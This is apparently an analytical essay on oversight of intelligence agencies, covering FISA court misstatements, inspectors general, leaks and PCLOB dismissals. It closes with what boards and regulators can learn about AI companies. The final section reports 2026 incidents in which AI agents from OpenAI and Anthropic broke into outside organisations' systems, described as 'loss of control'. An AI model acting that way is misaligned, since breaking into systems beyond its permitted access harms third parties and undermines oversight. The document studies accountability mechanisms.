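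Some members of Congress claimed more than the evidence of excessive optimism supported. Representative Mike Pompeo, a Republican, said the command's intelligence leaders had "manipulated" its reports. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, put more of the blame on an insular process that left too little room for dissent, which fits the inspector's conclusion better.

The inspector took about nineteen months to reach that finding. That may be reasonable for an inquiry into what officials intended, but a president deciding how to fight the war in 2015 needed to know much sooner whether the reports were reliable. A comparison with another agency's estimates would have been more useful for that than a finding about anyone's motives.

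### The intelligence inspector's complaint in 2026

In June 2026, Christopher Fox, the inspector general of the intelligence community, told the House intelligence committee that his investigators can't look "directly under the hood", because the agencies control access to their own systems, personnel and records (Fox, 2026, *Statement for the Record*). He said his investigators routinely encounter tactics of "delay, deter, deny", which can stretch an investigation of a few weeks into months or years.

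Fox's office has a legal right of direct access to information, and an agency can't refuse merely because the information is classified or belongs to a compartment. Fox complained that nobody enforces this right, and he gave three examples of slow cases.

| Case | Start | Delay | Whom investigators were waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee bought illegal firearm components from a Chinese company | February 2023 | 19 months for a decision not to prosecute | Justice Department |
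| A contractor searched 159 people's security profiles without permission | June 2021 | 16 months before the first interview with the contractor, and 15 more before removal | FBI, before the interview |
| A former senior official lobbied intelligence staff over contracts worth tens of millions of dollars | March 2021 | 45 months before the first interview with the official | Justice Department |

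The delays were serious. The employee who bought the firearm parts kept a job and a security clearance while investigators waited. But these cases don't support Fox's main charge very well, because by his own account the investigators were mostly waiting for federal law enforcement, not for an intelligence agency to hand over its records.

A fourth, more relevant example concerns complaints under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, which lets employees report an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a false statement to Congress, without leaking secrets. The inspector has 14 days to decide whether a complaint is urgent and appears credible. If so, the inspector sends it to the director of national intelligence, who has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. Fox's office received 52 such complaints in five years.

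In October 2025, a private citizen told staff in the national intelligence director's office about alleged crimes by someone at another agency. The staff notified the agency by phone and shared a draft memorandum with its leaders. The draft then spread to at least three other government bodies, and its contents appeared in the press. The agency's security office opened an investigation, but only into the director's staff. Officials there later admitted to Fox's team that they knew the agency had no authority to investigate the staff on its own.

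In January 2026 Fox received a complaint about the agency's conduct and asked several of its offices for their records. One was the office of the agency's own inspector general, which had started a separate review without telling him. Days later, one of Fox's investigators asked whether that office had any inquiry into the matter. The office had been running its review for eight days by then, but it replied that it was unaware of any "responsive documents".

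Fox had to decide on the 14th day without being confident that he had the necessary evidence. An agency can therefore weaken a review by answering slowly or narrowly for two weeks. Another inspector general contributed to the problem here, so having more inspectors does not necessarily give an overseer more independent sources.

Fox did not name the agency or include its side. Someone at the agency may have read the question too literally, or may not have known about the review. Fox's office is also housed with the staff the agency was investigating. A reader would need the messages between the two inspectors' offices, and the dates when each learned what the other was doing, to judge this fairly.

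Fox was also asking for more power. He supported the Intelligence Community Inspector General Parity Act, a bill that would give his office criminal investigators with law enforcement authority. He said 25 other inspectors general already have such authority, and that his office covers 18 intelligence organisations with a fraction of the staff of its larger counterparts. In the latest six-month period, his office had completed 11 investigations and received 1,177 new hotline contacts.

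Trained criminal investigators could probably have moved faster in his first three cases, though the Justice Department would still have decided whether to prosecute. It is less clear that they would have helped much with a 14-day deadline, because the inspector would still have to know what to ask for from an agency that knew which records it had.

Fox also claimed that an inspector with these powers could have uncovered past intelligence abuses sooner. History only partly supports this. Without powers of arrest, CIA inspectors found out in 1963 about drug tests on unwitting people, and in 2003 about unauthorised interrogation methods. In both cases the problem was that the findings, or the evidence behind them, did not reach Congress.

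### Delay and dismissal

Even an inspector general who gets the facts in time may be unable to get them to Congress. In August 2019 an intelligence employee complained about President Donald Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. Michael Atkinson, then the inspector general of the intelligence community, found the complaint urgent and credible within the 14-day deadline. The acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, did not forward it, and the Justice Department advised that it was not an "urgent concern" as the law defined the term.

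Atkinson told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed, and they received it on 25 September, about three weeks late. His warning solved the problem that had stopped Congress over Iran, when the committees did not know that a finding was missing. The following April, Trump announced that he was dismissing Atkinson, giving Congress the required 30 days' notice but putting Atkinson on leave immediately.

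In 2022 Congress tightened the rules for dismissing inspectors general. A president must now give 30 days' notice and detailed reasons specific to each inspector. On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving either. The dismissal emails cited changing priorities. Those dismissed included the inspectors general of the defense and state departments.

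Eight of the inspectors general Trump had dismissed sued in February 2025. That September, federal judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were illegal but refused to reinstate the inspectors. She reasoned that Trump could give Congress the required notice and remove them again after 30 days.

The effect on other inspectors is harder to establish, because nobody can count the inquiries they decided not to open. An inspector who expects to lose the job for embarrassing the administration has a reason to avoid sensitive inquiries. Fox, by contrast, blamed "a passive culture among inspectors general" for failing to fill gaps in oversight over several decades. The two explanations could both be true, since passive inspectors would be unlikely to become bolder if they were easier to dismiss.

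Presidents and the Senate can also weaken the office by leaving it without a confirmed head. The CIA had no confirmed inspector general from the end of January 2015 until June 2021. Including shorter vacancies, the post has lacked a Senate-confirmed inspector for about ten of the almost 36 years since the first one took office. Acting officials can do good work, but those who hope for the permanent job depend on the president for the nomination.

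### Why outside auditors have not filled the gap

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, is better protected from presidents than inspectors general are. Only Congress can remove its head, who serves a 15-year term. But the office has had far more trouble getting access to the CIA. One of its officials, Harry Hinton, testified in 2001 that it had not actively audited the agency since the early 1960s, when it stopped because the CIA was not giving it enough information to do the work.

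By 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had largely given up trying to audit intelligence agencies. Aftergood (2006), in *GAO Says It Will Forego Oversight of Intelligence*, reported that the GAO claimed the legal authority to do so but said it lacked the agencies' cooperation, and would therefore examine intelligence matters only when one of the two intelligence committees asked. Aftergood argued that this made the committees responsible for using the auditors. A committee that never asked for an audit could not blame the CIA alone for what it did not know.

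Congress tried to improve the auditors' access in 2010 by requiring the director of national intelligence to write rules for it. The resulting 2011 directive told agencies to cooperate, but said they should generally not give the auditors information for reviews of core intelligence work, including collection operations, analysis and funding.

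## Whether secret courts and leaks correct a false record

Unlike an auditor, a judge can refuse an intelligence agency permission to act and make its officials explain themselves under oath. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has these powers over national-security surveillance, but it usually hears only the government, and in secret. If officials give it a false account, the people under surveillance can't object, because they don't know about the case. For the error to come out, someone inside the government has to report it or someone has to leak it.

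### How the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court works

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after the Church Committee's inquiry. The chief justice chooses its 11 judges from the ordinary federal courts, and they serve for up to seven years.

To wiretap someone in the United States as a suspected spy, FBI agents set out the facts in a sworn statement. Justice Department lawyers turn this into an application, and a judge on a secret court decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is working for a foreign power. The court's legal staff usually read a draft and may send back questions, but the court has no investigators. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, said in 2013 that the court was "forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information that is provided".

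Ordinary courts also hear only the government when it asks for a wiretap or a search warrant, as a judge noted in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *BR 13-109 Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013). But a drug suspect whose phone the police tapped normally finds out later, and a defence lawyer can attack the sworn statement at trial. Most targets of intelligence surveillance never find out, and courts have almost never let a defendant read the application. An agent who misstates a fact therefore runs little risk that the other side will expose it.

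From 1979 to 2012 the court approved almost 34,000 applications and rejected 11, which led critics to call it a rubber stamp. Those figures don't show how often the government changed an application after a judge's questions. Walton told senators that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in about 24 percent of the matters submitted between July and September 2013. Such questions can expose a weak argument or an obvious gap, but they are much less likely to expose a false statement that agents made confidently.

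### The NSA's list of telephone numbers

From May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court let the NSA collect American telephone companies' call records in bulk. The records showed who had called whom and when, but not what they said. Almost all of them concerned people nobody was investigating, which the court later acknowledged would ordinarily have been reason enough to refuse permission.

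The court had approved the programme because officials swore that the records were vital to finding terrorists and the NSA promised to search them only under strict rules. Before searching the archive for a telephone number, analysts needed a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was linked to particular terrorist groups.

The NSA also kept an "alert list" of numbers, which its computers compared every day with the incoming records. In August 2006 it told the court that all 3,980 numbers on the list had met the rules for inclusion, and it gave similar descriptions in every later report until December 2008. But most of the numbers had not been approved under the suspicion standard. On 15 January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list (about 11 percent) had been approved. The totals in the reports were also wrong, because the NSA had taken them from a separate list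 of approved numbers.

The error came to light because Justice Department lawyers at a briefing on 9 January 2009 asked how the list worked. They had attended at least eight earlier oversight sessions on the programme, but as far as NSA records show, nobody raised the issue at those sessions. After the briefing, the lawyers checked their understanding by email and notified the court on 15 January.

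In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Regarding Preliminary Notice of Compliance Incident Dated January 15, 2009* (2009), Walton asked who had known about the problem and why three NSA offices with a duty to review the programme had missed it. He also raised the possibility of holding officials in contempt.

The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, answered in a sworn declaration attached to the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) that the oversight offices had concentrated on searches of the stored archive. In April 2006 the NSA inspector general's office had suggested describing the alert process in the proposed court order, but the agency did not do so. Later that year the staff running the programme gave the inspectors the same false information the court received, that the numbers on the list were approved.

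Other violations did not involve the alert list. Thirty-one analysts searched the records in April 2008 using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked, without realising that they were searching those records. The NSA retrained its analysts and changed the software, but two analysts then searched using another 280 unapproved numbers.

On 2 March 2009 Walton concluded that the privacy rules had been broken so often that they had "never functioned effectively". He wrote that the court had to rely heavily on the government to monitor such a large programme, and that he no longer trusted it to do so. He barred the NSA from searching the records for intelligence without the court's permission in each case, except to deal with an imminent threat to life.

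Walton did not stop the NSA from collecting the records, because officials still said they were vital to national security. The NSA had sent the FBI 275 reports in almost three years, but the government cited only three new preliminary investigations. Walton found these unimpressive and asked for a fuller account of the programme's value. That September, the court let the NSA resume approving its own searches.

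### Can an agency mislead a court without anyone lying?

Suppose a programmer knows that a list contains unapproved numbers but never sees the reports to the court. A lawyer who misunderstands the software writes in those reports that every number is approved. Neither is lying, but the court still receives a false statement. Only someone who knows both the software and the reports can spot the error.

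Alexander gave much the same explanation, saying that "no single person" had a complete technical understanding of the system. The lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", but they used the same terms to mean different things and missed the mistake. Later reports repeated it.

This explanation has a weakness. Alexander identified 11 employees who had known, or might have known, that the list contained unapproved numbers. Five of them, including two lawyers, were also on the distribution list for the inaccurate reports. He cautioned that they had not necessarily read the reports.

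NSA lawyers had also cleared the list's use in May 2006. They thought the court's limits on searching "archived data" did not apply to records that had not yet reached the archive. Walton wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity", because it would let the NSA avoid the rule by deciding where to store the data.

Carelessness still seems more likely than a plan to deceive. NSA staff had put the procedure in writing, and they described it when the Justice Department's lawyers asked. But most of the evidence about their intentions came from the agency's own review, and the government had a reason to emphasise good faith, since criminal contempt requires a wilful violation. Walton found that the false reports, whatever their cause, had kept the court from stopping daily violations for more than two years, but he did not decide whether anyone had lied.

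Honest mistakes can also tend to favour an agency. Analysts would probably have complained within days if the software had blocked numbers they were entitled to search, but they had no similar reason to complain when it searched too much.

Alexander ordered engineers to trace the records through the whole system. In February 2009 they found a second automated tool that had also been using unapproved numbers since 2006.

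### The third misstatement in three years

The next case concerned the content of internet messages. Section 702 of the surveillance law lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, under general rules that the court approves. The NSA gets most of these messages from internet companies. It collects about 9 percent from cables and other links as the traffic passes through, which it calls "upstream" collection.

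The court had understood that upstream collection picked out individual messages to, from or about a target. On 2 May 2011 the government told it that the NSA was collecting whole "transactions", which could contain many messages. If an email service sent a user's inbox as one bundle and one message mentioned a target's address, the NSA might take the entire bundle. Some of the other messages might be between Americans who had nothing to do with the target.

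Judge John Bates asked for figures, and the NSA reviewed by hand a sample of 50,440 of the roughly 13.25 million transactions collected in six months. In the sample, 5,081 transactions contained more than one message, and 10 of those included at least one message sent entirely within the United States. From this the NSA estimated that it collected between 2,000 and 10,000 transactions like those 10 each year.

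The NSA had not checked single-message transactions. When the court asked about them, the agency said that the share of purely domestic messages should be no higher than in the bundles, where it was 10 in 5,081, or about 0.2 percent. Bates applied this rate to the roughly 11.9 million single-message transactions and got 23,000 domestic messages in six months. The NSA might therefore be collecting as many as 46,000 more a year, several times its original estimate.

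So a court without investigators could still learn a good deal once it knew what to ask. Until then, its judges had repeatedly approved the programme without knowing how it worked.

On 3 October 2011, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that the NSA's rules for handling the bundles violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. Judge Bates was "troubled" that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme for the third time in less than three years.

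| Programme | What the court had been told | What the NSA was doing | How long before the error was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone records | Numbers on the alert list had met the required standard | Using mostly unapproved numbers | Almost 3 years |
| Records of internet communications | The NSA collected only authorised kinds of data | Collecting some unauthorised data in almost every record | About 5 years |
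| Upstream collection | The NSA collected separate messages | Collecting whole bundles | About 3 years |

Lawfare, a website on national-security law, noted that Bates called the upstream error a misrepresentation but credited the government for disclosing it. The Justice Department's willingness to report mistakes is a safeguard, but the court still depended on the government to notice them.

The NSA tightened its rules, Bates approved them on 30 November, and the collection continued without interruption. The public did not learn of the ruling until August 2013 (Savage, 2017, *NSA Declassifies Internet Surveillance Files from 2011 Case*).

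The new rules prohibited analysts from searching the upstream data for Americans' names or addresses. In October 2016 the government told the court that analysts had broken this rule far more often than it had disclosed. Internal NSA reviews had already found violations, but the government had not mentioned them at a hearing earlier that month, which the court blamed on an institutional "lack of candor." In 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target.

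### The Carter Page applications

Unlike the NSA cases, which involved complicated systems, the best-known error in an application to wiretap one person concerned facts in the FBI's own files. In October 2016 the FBI got permission to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign whom it suspected of working with Russia. The court renewed the permission three times in 2017.

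Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, published a review of the four applications in December 2019. His staff had examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses. He found 17 significant errors and omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals.

For example, the FBI left out that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency, later identified as the CIA, and had told that agency about some of his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. The FBI also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. In January 2017 the main source for those reports gave the FBI an account that conflicted with parts of them, but agents did not tell the court.

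One official, the FBI lawyer Kevin Clinesmith, falsified evidence by altering an email to state that Page had not been a source for the other agency. He later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to seek the surveillance, but he also said that the agents had not satisfactorily explained their errors.

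The court responded that the FBI had violated its "heightened duty of candor", which applies because nobody argues the other side. The Justice Department conceded that at least the last two applications had not been justified. By then the surveillance had been over for more than two years. The court did not discover the errors itself, and Horowitz investigated them only after the case had become a national political dispute.

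Horowitz then checked whether the problem went beyond one case. The FBI is supposed to keep a file supporting every factual claim in an application. His office selected 29 applications from other investigations. The FBI could not find the files for four of them. The other 25 all had apparent errors or inadequately supported claims, an average of about 20 per application.

The Justice Department later reported 209 errors in the 29 applications to the court and considered only four material. Horowitz's final audit in 2021 found more than 200 further cases in which the files did not adequately support the applications.

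The audit suggests that careless record-keeping was common. It is much weaker evidence of whether agents often withheld important facts, because comparing an application with its supporting file can show that a claim lacks support but may not reveal what the agents left out. The worst problems in the Page case were omissions. The department later began checking some applications for completeness as well as accuracy.

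### Clapper's answer to the Senate

On 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans". Clapper answered, "No, sir," then added, "Not wittingly." At the time the NSA was collecting most Americans' telephone records.

Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, already knew this. His office had sent Clapper the question the day before the public hearing, and afterwards gave him a chance to correct his answer. Clapper did not correct it, and Wyden could not reveal the truth without disclosing classified information.

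So the false answer misled the public and any members of Congress who did not know about the programme. Those members were uninformed partly because other overseers had not told them. In 2011 the Justice Department prepared a paper on the programme so that members of Congress could read about it before they voted to renew the law, but the House intelligence committee did not pass the paper on to the rest of the House.

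Clapper, who was never prosecuted, later gave two explanations for his answer. In a television interview in June 2013 he said he had answered in the "least untruthful" way he could, which suggests that he knew the answer was false. Later that month he wrote to the committee that his answer was "clearly erroneous" and that he had not thought of the telephone programme. These explanations are hard to reconcile. A witness questioned about a secret programme at a public hearing is in a difficult position, but Clapper could have asked to answer in private.

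### What the Snowden disclosures changed

On 5 June 2013 The Guardian published a secret court order requiring a Verizon company to hand over its customers' call records. The source was Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who had copied many classified documents and taken them to Hong Kong. The United States charged him with espionage, and he has lived in Russia since.

*On the Bulk Collection of Tangible Things* (2014) recounts that news organisations had written about the collection years before the leak, and that people had already sued over it. The leak added an official document that the government could not easily deny.

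The leak provided the kind of evidence that earlier plaintiffs had lacked in the ordinary courts. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the people suing could not prove that the NSA had intercepted their messages. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could use the leaked order to show that the government was collecting its records. In May 2015 a federal appeals court agreed that the law did not authorise the telephone programme. Surveillance court judges had approved the programme for nine years, but none had written a full legal justification until after the leak.

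The disclosures also helped expose a false statement to the Supreme Court. In the 2013 case, Donald Verrilli, who represented the government, had assured the justices that prosecutors would tell defendants if evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. He apparently believed this, but later discovered that prosecutors had not been doing so. The Justice Department began notifying defendants in October 2013.

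Congress was slower to respond. In July 2013 the House rejected a proposal to end bulk collection, by 217 votes to 205. In June 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which left call records with the telephone companies and required the government to request them using specific search terms. The act also required the surveillance court to appoint an outside lawyer in cases that raise new or significant legal questions, unless it finds this inappropriate. The government must also review the court's important opinions and release as much of them as it can.

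An outside lawyer can challenge the government's interpretation of the law, but would have had trouble discovering that the NSA's alert list contained unapproved numbers, because the NSA would still have supplied the facts.

Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018 and again in 2024, when the public knew far more about it. Some members may therefore have accepted the programme because they thought it was useful, not because agencies had kept them uninformed.

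### Sagar on leaks as an unaccountable check

The political theorist Rahul Sagar argues in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that democracies need leaks but have no good way to control them. A state must keep some secrets, but like Weber and Glennon, he doubts that judges and legislators can reliably check how officials use secrecy. If overseers must keep the secrets they receive, the public can't judge whether they are doing their job. An insider can get around both problems by telling the press.

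Nobody elects leakers or the editors who publish their material. Many leakers stay anonymous to avoid losing their jobs or going to prison, so readers can't tell whether they are exposing wrongdoing or acting on a grudge. Sagar thinks that to be justified, a leaker should have clear evidence of serious wrongdoing, avoid disproportionate harm to public safety, release no more than necessary and be willing to be named.

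Snowden identified himself within days, and an appeals court later found the telephone programme unlawful. It is harder to argue that he took only what he needed. In 2016 the House intelligence committee claimed he had removed 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy. He and his supporters dispute the committee's account and say he let journalists decide what the public should see.

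Like agencies, leakers select information. The first reports on PRISM, the NSA's programme for getting messages from internet companies, wrongly said that the agency had direct access to the companies' servers. The reporters had relied on a single leaked slide that used similar wording, with nobody to explain it. The companies denied giving such access. The government was giving them particular addresses and requiring them to hand over the matching messages.

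Officials can also leak to promote the administration's policy, as the CIA did when it gave reporters inaccurate stories about its interrogations. The legal scholar David Pozen argued in 2013 that governments rarely punish leaks partly because senior officials find them useful. A reader who sees a secret document in a newspaper may not know whether the leaker meant to expose the administration or help it.

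This weakens the case for relying on leaks instead of formal oversight. A leak can alert overseers to a problem, but they still need to see the rest of the records. Lawful complaints to inspectors general do less damage to legitimate secrets, though they would not have given people outside the government a document to use in court.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was one body that could see the rest of the records. Congress created it on the 9/11 Commission's recommendation, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). It reviews counterterrorism programmes and advises Congress and the president. Its five members need Senate confirmation, come from both parties and can't work elsewhere in the executive branch.

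The board did not have a confirmed full-time chair until May 2013, shortly before Snowden's documents appeared. In January 2014 it published a report on the telephone programme, based on classified records and interviews with officials. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Walton had asked for this kind of evidence in 2009, when the government was telling him that the programme was vital. A three-to-two majority also concluded that the programme had no adequate legal basis.

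The board also supported the agencies on some points. In July 2014 it explained how PRISM worked, correcting the idea that the NSA had free access to companies' servers, and found that Section 702 had produced valuable intelligence. Its access to classified records let it test the claims of both the agencies and their critics. But the board began both reviews after the leak, so they are weaker evidence that such a board would find a hidden problem by itself.

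In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the board's Democratic members, including Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, who had refused emailed requests to resign within two days. The dismissals left one Republican, according to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025), so the board lost the quorum it needed to open new inquiries or issue reports in its own name. It had also lacked a quorum from early 2017 until October 2018, because presidents and the Senate had not filled its vacancies.

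LeBlanc and Felten sued, and their case went to Walton, who was by then sitting in his ordinary court. In May 2025 he ruled that the dismissals were illegal. He wrote that an unlimited power to remove members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, as The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* reported.

The D.C. Circuit (2025), an appeals court, suspended his order that July. In October it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter, a case about the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025).

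LeBlanc told Just Security that the loss of a quorum affected the board's work on the renewal of Section 702, due in 2026. He also said that European governments had relied on the board's reports for assurance that American agencies were protecting European citizens' data.

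## What boards, governments and auditors can learn about AI companies

AI companies can't classify their records as state secrets, but they do much of their work out of public view and usually understand it far better than any official does. Weber thought private business was the one field in which officials typically knew less than the people they supervised.

A company's directors should be better placed than a government regulator to learn what the company is doing, because they can demand its records and dismiss its chief executive. The board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried to remove its chief executive in 2023.

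### The OpenAI board's complaint

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Within five days Altman was set to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

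Helen Toner, one of those three, gave examples on a podcast in May 2024. She said the directors had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned the company's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, replied that an outside review had already found that safety concerns were not the reason for the dismissal.

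The law firm WilmerHale conducted that review for a committee of new directors. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, but not the full review. According to the summary, the lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. They found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They attributed his removal to a breakdown of trust, and noted that the old board had not held a full inquiry or given him a chance to respond.

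Trust can break down because of a lie, a misunderstanding or a quarrel over strategy. To tell these apart, an outsider would need to compare Altman's answers with what the directors asked and what he knew at the time. Senate staff could make that kind of comparison for the CIA, using its cables. WilmerHale's lawyers may have made it for Altman, but the public can't check whether they did.

The directors seem to have had few sources of their own. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified in a lawsuit in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from one executive, Mira Murati. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it depended on his staff for information and for the company's survival. Similarly, a president who needs an intelligence service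 can't easily threaten to close it.

Internal auditors might have been a better source of information for the directors. They work for the company but report to the board instead of the managers they check, so directors don't have to wait for an unhappy executive to come forward. But auditors who report only to a board don't inform regulators or the public, much as the CIA's inspector general reported only to the agency's director before 1989.

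### Systems that never leave the company

When a company releases an AI model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and rivals study it. Internal deployment, a company's use of its own models before or without releasing them, produces little such information. Internal models may also be riskier. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let internal systems change code or start training new models.

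Kwon and Casper argue that regulators face a circular problem with internal AI models. A regulator normally works out whether a law covers an activity and then demands the documents. But whether the law covers an internal model depends on facts held inside the company, such as how much computing power it used to train the model and what the model can do. The regulator can't compel the company to reveal those facts until it has established that the law applies.

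The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to give officials their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. But officials would first have to know which developers to ask. The bill would also ban developers from deploying a model that doesn't comply, but it defines deployment as letting someone outside the company use the model. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for years, and the government might find out only if an employee spoke up.

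The problem is less severe for famous companies. Officials already know that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train very large systems, so they don't need inside information to send them a request. The problem is worse with a developer nobody is watching, or with a particular model inside a well-known company. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to register. Officials will then know whom to ask, but not which models those companies are using internally. The Senate intelligence committee had much the same problem in 1986, when it knew the CIA well but didn't know that a presidential finding on Iran existed.

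California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act deal with internal use more directly than the other rules Kwon and Casper examined. Both require large developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Legislators chose not to require test results or logs, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for checking the summaries, so officials must take them on trust.

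A quarterly summary can also go out of date. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the model may be able to do much more, but the company decides whether any single change was big enough to report early. Both laws also require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively".

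European rules require more detail, mostly about models on the market. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer writes a detailed report when it puts a high-risk model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper think regulators would mainly receive a general description of safety procedures and reports of serious incidents. They also think the law may treat many internal models as being on the market once a company builds them into working systems. If Kwon and Casper are right, a developer might owe the detailed report for those models too, but nobody has tested this reading.

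The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and fine a developer that supplies incorrect or misleading information. This puts officials in a much stronger position than if they only received a summary, but they still have to know which model to ask about.

### How four incidents became known

In 2026 outsiders learned about four incidents at AI companies in different ways.

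| Incident | How it became known |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
| OpenAI's AI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June | OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September |
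| An incident at Google in May | Google confirmed it after a press report |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during faulty tests, from April | Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July |

The Hugging Face case shows that outsiders can sometimes raise an alarm about an AI company's internal use of its systems. OpenAI was testing the AI agents and had not released them to customers, but they harmed Hugging Face, which had its own records and a reason to investigate. The alarm was only partly effective because Hugging Face could announce that it had been attacked, but OpenAI's records were needed to show whose agents were responsible.

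The warning came much more slowly in Australia, where OpenAI notified the government roughly three months after the AI agents got in, and between ten days and six weeks after learning that they had. The company may have needed some of that time to find out what had happened, as the CIA did after its failed transfer of a suspected terrorist, but the dates alone don't show whether it was investigating or stalling.

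Anthropic's announcement is the best evidence that a company will report its own failures. But it came two weeks after Hugging Face drew attention to attacks by AI agents, so we can't tell what Anthropic would have done without that attention.

California already had an incident-reporting law, SB 53, when OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, but it did not cover the attack. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, explain that SB 53 covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report such an incident and RAISE gives them 72 hours, but both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These deadlines don't apply to events outside the definition. Congress's rules on covert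 action have a similar gap, because they don't apply when an administration calls a programme something other than covert action.

There may have been many more incidents. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet. The suit may produce evidence, because each side in an American lawsuit can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. The public learned about Sutskever's memorandum this way.

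### Employees as a source

If an internal system harms nobody outside the company, an employee may be the only person who can report a problem. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a letter saying they did not trust the companies to share information about risks voluntarily. They said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, they also objected that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they worried about were legal.

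SB 53 partly addresses this complaint. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but may not protect an engineer who works on something else and notices a problem by chance. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report concerns, and to update the employee who reported one every month on the investigation. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in the RAISE Act.

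Staff also need to know what their company promises them. In 2025 OpenAI was the only leading developer to have published its whistleblowing policy, according to The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies*. OpenAI did so after the public learned that it had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

Whistleblowers in AI companies have some advantages over intelligence officers. They can often find another job in the industry, and they do not risk an espionage charge by describing a safety problem to a regulator. They must still recognise that something is wrong and risk their careers to report it. They also tend to report failures, so a regulator that relies on them will learn little about how a company normally operates.

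### How much must an auditor see?

Auditors offer a more regular source of information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential records to check the leading developers' safety and security claims. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal models and how it makes decisions. Depending on the audit, they might need to interview staff and have access to the inside of a model, training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, and minutes of its decisions.

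Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the first, which they describe as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more confidential information and less trust in the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

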